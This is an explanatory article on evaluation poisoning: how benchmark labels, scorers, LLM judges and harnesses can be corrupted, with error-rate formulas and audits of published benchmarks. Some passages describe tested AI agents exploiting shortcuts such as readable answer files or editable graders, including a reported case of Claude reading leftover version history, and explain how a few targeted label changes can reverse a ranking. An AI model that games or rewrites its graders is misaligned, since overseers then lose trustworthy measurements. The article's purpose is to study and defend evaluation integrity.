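# Poisoned evaluation data, metrics and graders in AI benchmarking

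## How an evaluation pipeline produces a score, and where it can be corrupted

An evaluation gives an AI system a set of inputs, applies a grading rule to the outputs and reports the result as a number. Developers use these numbers to choose between models and to decide whether a new version is ready for customers. A benchmark is an evaluation that many developers run so that they can compare results.

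A benchmark score is meant to measure the system being tested, but it also depends on the test cases, the answers that count as correct, the code or language model that checks the outputs, and the software that adds up the results. An error in any of these can give a bad system a high score or a good system a low one. These errors are usually accidental. *Evaluation poisoning* is the deliberate corruption of evaluation data, metrics or graders to make the score misleading.

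*Ground truth* is the reference answer, label or end state that a grader compares an output with. An *evaluation dataset* is a fixed set of test cases together with their ground truth. A *grader* is anything that turns an output into a score. It may be a person, a *scorer* (ordinary code, such as a test suite, a string match or a database check) or a *judge* (a language model with instructions to grade). The *harness* is the software that runs the test cases, calls the graders and adds up the results. A grader that passes a bad output makes a *false acceptance*, and one that fails a good output makes a *false rejection*. Most of these definitions follow *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, but usage varies. For example, Databricks, a data-platform company, wraps its judges inside what it calls scorers.

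### One refund request, from conversation to score

In an invented but ordinary case, a retailer runs a customer-service agent, a language model that can look up orders, read the refund policy and issue refunds through software tools. The team tests every new version on 500 cases drawn from the agent's own traffic. The policy allows full refunds within 30 days of purchase; after that, a refund needs a supervisor's approval. One customer asks for a full $60 refund on a pair of headphones 41 days after buying them. The agent apologises and issues the refund without the required approval.

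The production system logs the conversation as a *trace*, which contains the messages, each tool call with its result, and the outcome. The outcome can differ from what the agent says. As Anthropic points out, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. Here the trace has to show that $60 left the company. If the logging code keeps the text but drops the tool calls, the trace shows only a courteous exchange, and the breach is easy to miss.

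The next step is sampling, since nobody tests on every conversation. The documentation for MLflow, an open-source platform for building and testing such agents, suggests that teams filter traces by measurable properties, such as a quality score below 0.7, and also read some by hand. Its sample script fetches up to ten production traces, attaches an expected answer to each and merges them into a dataset. Before attaching the answers, the script prints a count of the "successful" traces it found, although its filter checks only the operation's name and the environment. This is placeholder code, so the mismatch shouldn't be given much weight, but the script turns a production log into a test set in very few lines, none of which checks whether the conversations went well.

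Not all teams build their own datasets, but those that do often build them this way. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combines a survey with 20 case studies of deployed agents, found five teams with their own benchmark. Four of them had assembled it from existing material such as logs, test cases and support tickets. Teams in quite different businesses tended to start with a trusted set of questions and answers, collect user interactions, and expand the set with expert review.

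A labeller now writes the ground truth for the day-41 case: no refund is issued and the ticket waits for a supervisor. Labelling is hard even when nobody is trying to mislead anyone, as in the study *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026). Two people labelled 120 conversations involving airline and retail service agents, with the policy document in front of them. They agreed 65% of the time on whether the agent had complied with the policy. After they met and settled on a common criterion, they judged again and agreement rose to 74.2%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was still only 0.306.

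The labelled case joins the other 499 in the evaluation dataset, where it may stay for years. The other cases may come from different sources. Databricks' *Building MLflow evaluation datasets* lists domain experts' labels, imported data and synthetic examples as further sources of records, and MLflow gives each record a source type so that a team can tell them apart later.

When a new version is ready, the harness runs it on all 500 cases. For the day-41 case, a second language model plays the customer, and the new version handles the request from scratch in a copy of the order database. (A team can also grade recorded traces, which MLflow's *Evaluating (Production) Traces* recommends to save computation.) The scorer then compares the final state with the ground truth. In Anthropic's worked refund example, the scorer checks that the ticket is resolved, the refund went through, the agent verified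 the customer's identity and sent a confirmation, and the amount was at most 100. These checks are sensible when the customer is owed a refund, but if an engineer copies them to the day-41 case, they fail an agent that correctly holds the request and pass one that verifies the customer's identity, issues the refund and sends a confirmation.

The judge gets the transcript and a *rubric*, a metric defined in natural language. One line of Anthropic's rubric requires that the agent showed empathy, another that it relied on the policy it had looked up. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the judge as a function:

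R = P_θ(X, C)

R is the verdict, X is the material to grade, C is the context (instructions, criteria and worked examples), and θ is the judge model's parameters. X, C and θ are separate entry points for corruption because different people control them. The model's provider controls θ, the rubric's editor controls C, and the customer and the tested agent write most of X.

Finally, the harness reduces 500 sets of verdicts to one figure. Suppose a case passes only when both graders pass it, and the current version passes 410 cases while the new one passes 420. The team sees the score rise from 82% to 84% and ships the new version. The difference is only ten cases, so a handful of wrong labels could matter. Many companies have less evidence than this. In a survey of 27 AI product companies in *AlphaEval* (2026), 63% reported low confidence that model updates improve their products, and 25.9%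 had no explicit evaluation criteria.

### Who can change what

People outside the evaluation team can influence the result at nearly every step, and the table lists who they are. Its last column, on motives, is mostly conjecture based on each party's position, with few known cases to support it. One motive does come from a published source. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), a Cloud Security Alliance guide, warns of adversaries who use poisoned datasets or biased test cases to make benchmarks favour their own agents.

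| Step | What someone could alter | Who has the access | What they might gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation and logging | The text of the trace; the mix of requests, through fake conversations; the fields that the log keeps | Users; a competing developer posing as users; authors of the logging library | For users, an agent that goes on paying late refunds; for a competitor, a rival tuned to the wrong cases; for a library author, influence over many companies' records |
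| Sampling | The filter; the ratings on which the filter relies | The engineer who writes the query; users who rate conversations | An easier test; more weight for one group's complaints |
| Labelling | The expected outcome | Labellers and the firms that employ them | Pay for careless work; a bribe; a say in how the agent treats customers |
| Storage | Records, by adding, editing or deleting them | Dataset contributors, including outsiders if the dataset is public; a competing developer among them | Test cases that suit the contributor's own product |
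| Scorer | Limits, comparison rules, imported code | Engineers; library authors; the tested agent, if it can reach the files | A better score without a better agent; for a library author, the same effect at every company that installs the package |
| Judge | The rubric, the examples in the prompt, the judge model, text in the transcript aimed at the judge | Rubric editors; the model's provider; users; the tested agent | A standard that fits what the team has already built; a lenient verdict |
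| Averaging | Weights; the treatment of crashed or missing runs | Maintainers of the harness; the tested agent, if it can write to the results | A higher headline figure |
| Decision | The threshold for release; the choice of which score to report | Product managers; vendors | A launch on schedule; a sale |

The tested agent is the odd entry, having no salary or sales target. What it may have is access to files and tools, together with a training history that rewarded high scores. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, describe the resulting failure as a chain. The test setup exposes a shortcut, such as a readable answer file or an editable grader; the agent uses it; and readers of the benchmark take the score as evidence of skill. They measure the damage as

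G = S_exploit − S_intended

that is, the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. An exposed file that the agent never opens invalidates nothing, on their account, and a broken scoring path can produce a misleading score without any strategic behaviour by the agent. Anthropic reports a mild case from its internal evaluations, in which Claude gained an advantage on some tasks by examining the version history that earlier trials had left behind. An agent that does this has exploited a leak and left the grader and the ground truth intact. An agent that rewrites the scorer has corrupted the evaluation, although whether "deliberate" is the right word for that depends on questions about agents' goals that a trace alone may not settle.

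### Mistakes, drift and sabotage

Suppose the record for the day-41 case wrongly gives "full refund" as the expected outcome. An agent that waits for approval now fails, and one that pays the refund passes. The labeller may have misread the purchase date. The label may also have been right when she wrote it, under a 45-day window, but the retailer shortened the window in March and nobody updated the dataset. Or someone with editing rights may have changed the label so that a lenient agent, already built, would pass.

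In each of these histories, the record contains the same words and changes the score by the same amount. Each is a *ground-truth error*, a term that covers any wrong reference answer or label whatever its cause, but only the last is evaluation poisoning. Telling them apart requires knowing who wrote the label, when, and under which policy, and a dataset that holds only inputs and expected answers doesn't include that information. The remedies also differ. Correcting the label fully repairs the misread date, but a saboteur with editing rights would still have them. The same problem arises for automatic integrity checks, which have to distinguish compromise from variation that no adversary caused, as *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) notes.

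Drift can affect more than labels. Version 2.0 of Databricks' AI security framework divides the drift of deployed models into changes in the target, changes in the inputs and changes in how upstream systems collect the data. All three can affect the refund dataset: the retailer changes its policy, customers start asking about subscriptions that no test case covers, or a logging update renames a field that the scorer uses. The judge can also drift, because one model name can refer to different internal versions over time, as *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025), a study of method faults in security research on language models, points out. If the provider updates the judge between two releases of the refund agent, that update may account for part of the gain from 82% to 84%.

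### How this differs from poisoned training data and from contamination

"Data poisoning" usually means an attack on a model's training examples. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) covers the two standard forms. In label flipping, the attacker gives some training examples wrong labels, which lowers the model's quality generally. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger pattern in the training data, and the trained model misbehaves when the trigger appears but does well on ordinary inputs. To measure the harm, the experimenters test the trained model on clean data and, for backdoors, also measure how often the trigger produces the behaviour the attacker wanted. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) likewise defines the effect as the loss of accuracy relative to a similar model trained on unpoisoned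 data.

Both methods need a trustworthy test, and evaluation poisoning removes exactly that. The refund agent itself is unchanged. Customers get the same service as before, until somebody acts on the false score and ships the wrong version. The line blurs when a team also trains on its judge's verdicts, because a corrupted judge then spoils the agent as well as the measurement. (Databricks lists evaluation data poisoning as a risk in its own right but describes the harm partly as a skewed training process, which mixes the two.)

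*Contamination* occurs when test material gets into the model's training data, which makes the score too high even if every label is correct. Evertz and colleagues leaked 20% of a test set into the data for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.08 to 0.11, and kept rising almost in proportion as they leaked more. The retailer runs this risk whenever it fine-tunes on its own logs, since the day-41 conversation could easily end up in both the training set and the test set. Relabelling would not fix this, so the team would need test cases that the model has not seen.

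### Why the damage is hard to see

A team normally finds out that its agent misbehaves by evaluating it. If the evaluation is faulty, it may miss the misbehavior, and running it again will mostly give the same result.

Im's experiment measured this on 2,160 simulated service conversations, each graded by a scorer that compared the final database with the ground truth and by a judge that read the transcript without the ground truth. When run twice on the same conversation, the judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the scorer only 56.2% of the time. Of the 1,007 conversations that the scorer failed, the judge passed 929. In 11 conversations in the human-labelled sample, the agent had changed the database against policy, much like the day-41 refund. The judge passed all 11, even when its prompt included the policy document. The strongest judge model in the study passed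 6 of them without the policy document. With the document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations.

These figures come from one benchmark, with agent models from April 2025 and a single author who was also one of the two labellers, so the exact rates may not carry over. The scorer matched the human labels on whether the agent had handled the task correctly in only an estimated 81.8% of conversations. Even so, a team that had only the judge would have seen consistent, reproducible scores and missed all 11 breaches.

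Outside checks exist, but they are patchy. Among 31 respondents in *Measuring Agents in Production*, 74% had people verify outputs, 52% used judges and 42% used rules. The case-study teams that used judges sent experts the low-confidence verdicts and a random share of the high-confidence ones. Experts can catch a judge's confident errors only through that random share. Of the 20 case studies, 15 had no benchmark set and relied on user feedback, live comparisons between versions and monitoring.

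Faults that lower a score are probably more likely to be found than faults that raise it, because a disappointing score gives people more reason to investigate, though they do sometimes check flattering ones. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing research results. An Anthropic researcher investigated and found, among other problems, that the scorer rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After repairs, and with a less restrictive setup around the model, the score was 95%. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a newer model that seemed to have improved because it tended to limit the number of rows in its database queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Once an Anthropic engineer fixed the harness, much of the improvement disappeared.

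Anthropic's guide treats a task that no model passes as most likely broken. Tasks with high pass rates can "graduate" to the regression suite, the set of tests used to detect drops in performance. Tasks graded by a scorer that accepted everything would also graduate, unless someone followed the guide's other advice and read the transcripts.

Nearly all the measured faults in this literature, including the rounding rule, the harness defect and the disagreeing labellers, were accidents. Papers tend not to mention such accidents. Evertz and colleagues found at least one of nine methodological pitfalls in each of the 72 papers they reviewed, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls present. Deliberate corruption is known mostly from laboratory experiments. Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works on the security of judges and selected 45, and the attacks they review were devised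 and run by researchers. Sabotage of evaluations may be rare, or it may happen and be mistaken for a labelling error or an unusually good release. The published evidence can't yet distinguish between these possibilities.

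## What wrong labels and faulty graders do to a score: the statistical theory

The same few formulas apply to both accidental errors and sabotage. They show how far a score can differ from its true value and when two systems swap ranks.

### The pass-rate formula

Take a system that truly succeeds on a share p of the test cases, and a grader that returns pass or fail. The grader accepts a good output with probability s and a bad one with probability f. Good outputs therefore add s·p to the pass rate. Bad outputs make up the remaining 1 − p of the cases and add f·(1 − p). The observed pass rate q is the sum:

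q = s·p + f·(1 − p)

In medical testing, s is called the grader's sensitivity and 1 − f its specificity. Epidemiologists have long used this relation because false positives in a screening test distort estimates of how common a disease is. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) follows Rogan and Gladen (1978) in solving the relation for p to estimate the true rate when s and f are known.

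The formula can also be written as q = f + (s − f)·p, which is a straight line. A system that never succeeds still scores f, and one that always succeeds scores only s. The score is correct only at p = f/(f + 1 − s). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. Its score is correct for a system with 75% true accuracy, too high for weaker systems and too low for stronger ones.

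When s equals f, the score carries no information about the system. For example, a grader that accepts everything gives every system 100%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of deployed agents that handle customers' transactions, describes something close to this. Its judge, which was meant to flag defects, caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns and flagged nothing in one batch. Without labels from people, a reader can't use that 0% to put any limit on the true defect rate.

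### Equal error rates shrink the gap between two systems

Suppose system A truly succeeds on 80% of cases and system B on 76%, and the grader has s = 0.95 and f = 0.10 for both.

A: 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 78.0%

B: 0.95 × 0.76 + 0.10 × 0.24 = 74.6%

Both scores are too low, and A's lead has shrunk from 4.0 points to 3.4. Subtracting one line from the other shows why, since the constant f drops out:

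q_A − q_B = (s − f)·(p_A − p_B)

Here s − f is 0.85, and 0.85 × 4.0 = 3.4. As long as s is larger than f, the better system stays ahead on average. Schultzberg (2026) derives the same result in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* for a product team deciding whether a new version beats the old one.

Because the gap is smaller, the team needs more test cases to tell A and B apart. If it runs them on separate random samples, it needs about 46% more than it would with a perfect grader to reach the same confidence. With enough cases, it will still reach the right conclusion.

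### Error that depends on the system reverses the order

If the grader wrongly accepts B's bad outputs more often, so that f rises to 0.30 for B alone, B's score becomes 0.95 × 0.76 + 0.30 × 0.24 = 79.4%. B then leads by 1.4 points, although its true score is still four points lower.

The order reverses whenever

(f_B − f_A)·(1 − p_B) > (s − f_A)·(p_A − p_B)

The left side is the extra credit B gets for its bad outputs, and the right side is the lead A would have if the error rates were equal. With these numbers, B scores higher than A once f_B exceeds about 24%.

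A smaller difference in false rejection can do the same damage, because it affects good outputs, and a decent system produces more good outputs than bad ones. In A's case, a fall in s from 0.95 to just under 0.91 would be enough. In Schultzberg's example, the new version of a support agent raises the true success rate by 2.0 percentage points, to 65%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on the old version. If it is three percentage points less likely to accept a good output from the new version, the measured change is −0.25 points. Adding test cases only narrows the error bars around −0.25, so the team becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

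This can happen even when a grader doesn't know which system it is grading. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, point out that a judge reads traces, and that different agents produce different traces. They cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of web-agent runs with expert labels. Three judges accepted between 84% and 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third of the collection, but only between 18% and 48% of those in the longest third. At these rates, an agent with longer runs would lose credit for more of its successes. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they note that it doesn't show length itself to be the cause.

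*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines a different case, in which the judge's own answers served as the ground truth for multiple-choice questions. Such a judge marks correct answers as wrong on any question it gets wrong itself. It therefore underrates every model more accurate than it is, which is a problem when the goal is to find the best model.

The reversal also occurs in real data. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but it scored 12.7 points below Qwen with Mistral Large as the judge and 11.5 points below with Gemma 4 31B. Neither 95% confidence interval included zero. Much of the reversal is explained by s − f, which for the two judges respectively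 was 0.09 and 0.18 on Gemma's answers, against 0.38 and 0.53 on Qwen's. Favouritism towards a judge's own model family doesn't fit the results, since the Gemma judge also underrated the Gemma model.

Mathematics was a milder case. The two models' true scores differed by only 0.3 points, and s − f differed less between them, but both judges still put Gemma behind, by 4.6 and 3.8 points. None of these comparisons involved tampering. When systems are nearly tied, a modest difference in error rates is enough to make one appear better.

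Asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict does not reliably correct its errors. Ameur and colleagues show that, when repeat calls are independent, voting raises accuracy on the kinds of trace the judge usually gets right and lowers it on those it usually gets wrong. A judge that is right 40% of the time on one kind of trace is right only 35% of the time after a vote of three. Statistical correction for the judge's error rates helps only if the rates are accurate for each system. In a simulation with four agents, correction using one shared pair of error rates never recovered the true ranking in 250 attempts.

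Judge errors don't always reverse a ranking. In *KnowVis* (2026), a test of world knowledge in image generators, the evaluators corrected the judge's errors on 50 prompt-image pairs from five models. The top model stayed first, and no model moved by more than one rank. The formula predicts this when the true gaps between models are wide or the judge errs about equally on all of them. The sample is small, and the paper does not extend the result to the full benchmark.

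### How few test cases an attacker needs

The errors discussed so far occur at some rate across all cases of a kind. Someone who can choose which cases contain errors needs far fewer errors to have the same effect on a score.

In a hypothetical test of 500 cases, the grader applies the reference answers without error, and system A passes 400 cases while system B passes 380. An attacker finds a case that A answers correctly and B answers wrongly, and replaces the reference answer with B's wrong answer. A loses a pass and B gains one, so the lead falls by two. Ten such changes leave the systems level at 390. Eleven changes, or 2.2% of the dataset, put B ahead by 391 to 389.

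The attacker can't run out of suitable cases, because if A leads by 20, it passes at least 20 cases that B fails. Reversing a lead of an even number of cases takes half that number of changed labels, plus one. The refund agent's new version led by ten cases, so six changed labels would have reversed the release decision.

This attack requires knowing both systems' answers, which B's developer can easily get if the test set is public and A is for sale. An attacker who can only replace reference answers with ones that neither system gives must change 21 cases, because A loses passes but B gains none. Deleting cases that only A passes also takes 21.

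Random errors have a much smaller effect. If a careless labeller replaces 11 randomly chosen reference answers with answers that neither system gives, A loses 8.8 passes on average and B loses 8.4, so the lead shrinks by less than half a case. The targeted version moves the lead by 22 cases, 50 times as much, with the same number of wrong labels. An audit that reports only the share of wrong labels in a dataset would therefore miss which labels are wrong, which matters most in a deliberate attack.

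Significance tests offer some protection. If the two runs are treated as separate samples, a lead of 4 points on 500 cases is only about 1.5 standard errors, so a careful reader would not have declared A the winner even before the attack. To give B a false lead that passes the usual 5% test, the attacker must change 23 reference answers, or 4.6% of the dataset. Many leaderboards print ranks without error bars, and on those an attack that changes fewer answers is enough. These calculations describe what an attacker could do and are not evidence that anyone has done it.

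### The ceiling on a perfect system

Wrong reference answers also limit the score a system can earn by answering correctly. If a share w of the reference answers is wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 1 − w, or 98% when 2% are wrong. A system that scores higher must have matched some of the wrong answers, which is a possible sign of contamination.

The effect on failures is larger than the effect on scores. Let e be a system's true error rate on the correctly labelled cases. Its failures then come from two sources, w from the wrong reference answers and (1 − w)·e from its own mistakes. The share of failures that the dataset causes is

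w / (w + (1 − w)·e)

With w fixed at 2%, that share grows quickly as systems improve:

| True error rate on correctly labelled cases | Reported score | Share of failures due to wrong reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78.4% | 9% |
| 5% | 93.1% | 29% |
| 1% | 97.0% | 67% |

Every row has the same ten wrong reference answers among its 500 cases, while the system's own mistakes fall from 98 to about 25 and then to about five. So as a model gets stronger, a developer who studies its failures is increasingly studying errors in the test. Anthropic is suspicious of tasks that no model passes for the same reason.

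Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with one label each, whose 50,000 validation images other researchers had relabelled by hand. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the images that ResNet-50, a standard older classifier, got wrong, the figure was 28%. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 of the main classifiers got wrong, it was 61%. Guo writes the relation as follows, with the letters changed here to avoid a clash:

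share of wrong labels among the survivors = w·c / r

The "survivors" are the images that every classifier fails, r is the share of all images that survive, and c is the share of wrongly labelled images that survive. Guo's counts imply that about a fifth of the wrongly labelled images survived all 66 classifiers, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Benchmark builders who make a test harder by keeping only the items that current models fail will therefore tend to raise its share of wrong labels, unless they check the labels afterwards.

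By the same arithmetic, at least one classifier gave the wrong label that ImageNet expected on roughly four fifths of the wrongly labelled images. These models learned from ImageNet's own training labels and may have picked up the mistakes in them. A model that has done so can score above the simple ceiling of 1 − w, because part of its score comes from agreeing with the errors.

### Errors at several stages

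Errors can enter a score at several stages. If the errors at each stage don't depend on what happened earlier, and the error rates are the same for both systems, their effects on the gap multiply. Suppose 5% of the reference answers are wrong, and these reject good outputs without accepting bad ones. The grader has the same s − f of 0.85 as before, and 4% of runs crash at random and count as failures. The gap shrinks to 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.96 ≈ 0.775 of its true size. A scores 71.6% and B scores 68.5%, so A's lead falls from 4 points to 3.1.

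Aggregation alone can reverse the order when it treats the systems differently. Suppose the labels and the grader are perfect, but 30 of B's 120 failures are crashes, A never crashes, and the harness leaves crashed runs out of the average. B then scores 380 out of 470, or 80.9%, and overtakes A, which scores 80%.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, proposes a general rule for how such losses build up in agent benchmarks:

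V_total ≤ V1 × V2 × V3

Each V runs from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). V1 is how well the test tasks match the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. V2 is how closely results with simulated users agree with results with real ones, and V3 is how closely raters agree on the outputs. Losses of 30%, 20% and 25% at the three layers leave at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42% of the "valid signal". Caban presents this as a conceptual bound without a proof, and it assumes that failures at the three layers are independent.

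The share of cases that stay sound depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose each V is the share that one stage leaves sound, with values of 70%, 80% and 75%. If the faults fall independently, 42% of cases are sound after all three stages. If they fall on the same cases, perhaps because a confusing task also confuses the simulated user and the judge, up to 70% are. If they overlap as little as possible, only 25% are. On this reading, the product is one possible value and not an upper bound.

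Caban worries about an error in the opposite direction. When one provider's models write the tasks, play the users and grade the results, the estimates of V1, V2 and V3 may be too high, because they come from studies of other pipelines without that shared bias. This is plausible, but it concerns the accuracy of the estimates and doesn't justify multiplying them when faults overlap.

Multiplying validities also treats every fault as a loss of signal, although errors can cancel. For example, the grader with s = 0.95 and f = 0.10 gives exactly the right score to a system that succeeds on two thirds of its cases. The rule also can't predict reversals, which depend on differences between systems.

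Caban doesn't calculate a total for any of the paper's five benchmark configurations. τ-bench (customer service), OSWorld (desktop computer tasks) and SWE-bench (software repair) use fixed rules as scorers and have no second rater, so V3 is undefined. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, uses a judge for some tasks, but nobody has published a comparison of that judge with people. Even consistent scoring wouldn't show that the scores are correct, since a scorer that searches for the word "Paris" will accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time.

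The values Caban gives are rough. The V1 of 0.62 for τ-bench's retail tasks comes from its airline tasks, where an agent passed 38% by doing nothing. Caban also acknowledges that the V1 values for OSWorld and SWE-bench are based on faults that the original study classed as errors in checking outcomes. Those faults look more like V3, so the same fault could count twice. The model is a fair warning that moderate faults at several stages can combine to produce a poor measurement, but it doesn't yet support a percentage for any benchmark.

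### What the formulas cannot supply

None of this shows how large s, f and w are in practice. The pass-rate formula has one observed number and three unknowns. A score of 78% fits system A and the grader described above equally as well as a system that truly succeeds on 60% of cases, with a grader that accepts every good output and 45% of the bad ones.

Ameur and colleagues prove that more data of the same kind can't determine an agent's true success rate if some of its traces are of a type on which nobody has checked the judge against people. In their worked example, where this applies to 20% of the traces, the data are consistent with any true rate from 44.5% to 64.5%. For the same reason, tampering can't be detected from a score.

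People have to estimate the error rates by checking outputs and reference answers one by one. The formulas assume that each output is clearly good or bad, but Im's two labellers often disagreed about which it was.

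## Audits of reference answers in published benchmarks

For several years, research groups have been re-checking the reference answers of published benchmarks. They report error rates from under 1% to more than 60%, and much of the variation comes from how they chose the items to check and what they counted as an error. The errors appear accidental, and none of the auditors discussed here reports tampering.

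Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm picked out suspicious labels, and crowd workers checked them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, re-annotated by hand thousands of questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on which most language model developers reported scores. They published the result as MMLU-Redux. They estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contained an error, but in virology the figure was 57%.

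### Using disagreement between models to find wrong answers

Re-checking tens of thousands of items by hand is rarely practical, so most recent audits first select items that look suspicious. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) did this for 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of these benchmarks test judges and reward models (models trained to score responses) by asking which of several responses is best. The other three contain multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics.

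Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions from the same answer sheets. Land and Bikel put 114 models in the place of the pupils. For each item, they fit a curve for the probability P that a model of ability θ gives the reference answer:

P = c + (d − c)·σ(a(θ − b))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The difficulty b sets where the curve bends, and a sets how sharply it bends. The floor c is roughly the chance of a lucky guess. The ceiling d is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model gives the reference answer. On a sound item, d should be close to 1, however hard the item is. If the reference answer is wrong, stronger models are less likely to give it, and the curve falls.

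Land and Bikel first estimate the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which stronger models generally do better, so that bad items don't distort the scale. Then they hold the abilities fixed and fit each item twice, once with d forced to 1 and once with d forced to 0. The indicator is the difference in fit:

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

where ℓ is the average log-likelihood of the models' responses. A positive value means that the responses fit a falling curve better than a rising one. Of the 19,164 items that they could fit this way, 874 had a positive value.

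Land and Bikel relied mainly on another model, GPT-5.4, to check whether the flagged items were wrong. They gave it each item along with other models' arguments for and against the reference answer, and it classed the answer as correct, wrong or subjective (more than one answer is defensible). It classed 81% of the flagged items as wrong or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Among the 200 items with the highest Δℓ, excluding the subjective ones, 95% were wrong.

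Because the 3% applies to about 18,000 items, it implies that the method missed roughly 550 wrong or subjective answers, compared with about 700 that it caught. A much simpler method, ranking items by how often the ten strongest models fail to give the reference answer, does nearly as well. Of the top 874 items in that ranking, 78.6% have wrong or subjective answers.

A more serious worry is that GPT-5.4 may make the same mistakes as the other strong models whose disagreement put an item on the list. Land and Bikel got almost the same ranking after removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models, but this can't rule out errors that strong models have in common. They also read the items with the highest indicator values themselves and found that GPT-5.4 had correctly identified many faults, though it sometimes supported a reference answer when the item had no single best answer.

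Strong models can also agree on a wrong answer. The method flagged 6 of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions included only if two independent experts answered them correctly. Land and Bikel counted these six as false alarms. The method cannot distinguish a wrong reference answer from a question on which weak models guess and strong ones converge on a tempting wrong option. Land and Bikel therefore describe a high Δℓ as a reason to review a question, not to change its label.

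The flagged items made up less than 1% of the questions derived from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 32% of the hard chat items in RM-Bench, a test of reward models. RM-Bench is designed to test whether reward models prefer style over substance, so its hard items pair a terse response labelled better with a longer, well-formatted one containing an error. Often the terse response is too short to be useful. For example, the reference answer to a request for an escargot recipe is a one-sentence summary, while the rejected response gives ingredients, quantities and an oven temperature.

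Preference labels are harder still to audit, because they record which response a person liked better. The test split of HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, has 8,552 comparisons labelled this way. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) looked for labels that clash with those on similar conversations. For each comparison, they found the 15 most similar ones and showed them to a language model, one at a time, as worked examples. They measured how much each example changed the model's probability for the human's choice, and flagged the 450 comparisons with the most extreme results in either direction. They then gave Gemini 3.1 Pro each flagged comparison alongside its most contradictory neighbour, to judge whether either label was reversed.

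Gemini confirmed 191 errors. That total apparently includes some of the neighbours, since Gemini found fault with only 31.5% of the 450 flagged comparisons, or about 142. It also found fault with 18.4% of comparisons drawn at random. If that rate held across the whole split, there would be more than 1,500 errors, about eight times the number confirmed among the comparisons Song and colleagues checked.

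Both numbers also depend on how strict the reviewer is. When Song and colleagues gave the same material to Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8, at least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38. No person re-labelled the test split. As further evidence, Song and colleagues report that three other models disagreed with the human label on 73% to 83% of the 191 errors, against about 37% of all comparisons. But agreement among models is weak evidence that people misjudged human preferences, and they acknowledge that the models' shared tendencies may explain part of it.

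### Working out the answer again

Auditors can judge reference answers more reliably when a written rule determines the answer. MedCalc-Bench asks a model to read a patient's case notes and compute one of 55 medical scores. Its builders had GPT-4 extract the relevant facts and wrote scripts to compute the reference answers from them. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) checked all 1,047 test cases in three rounds.

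In the first round, Ye and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the reference answer and its derivation, and had it check each case five times for clinically meaningful mistakes. They flagged the 279 cases (26.6%) in which at least four of the reviews reported a mistake. Some mistakes came from GPT-4, which in one case seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin. Others came from the scripts, one of which counted part of a coma score twice. Some questions made no sense for the patient, such as one that called for a high blood sugar correction when the patient's blood sugar was low. A physician reviewed seven of the flagged cases and agreed with Gemini on all seven.

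For the second round, Gemini recomputed the scores from only the notes and the question, again five times per case. The five attempts agreed well enough to give a new answer for 887 cases. The new answer differed from the original by more than 5% in 220 of them, and Gemini marked another 66 cases as unanswerable from the notes. Together, these cases make up 27.3% of the test set.

Finally, Ye and colleagues picked 50 of these disputed scores where the two answers were furthest apart, and three physicians from the research team computed them, most without seeing either answer. Each case went to one physician. The physicians agreed with the new answer in 37 cases and with the original in 10.

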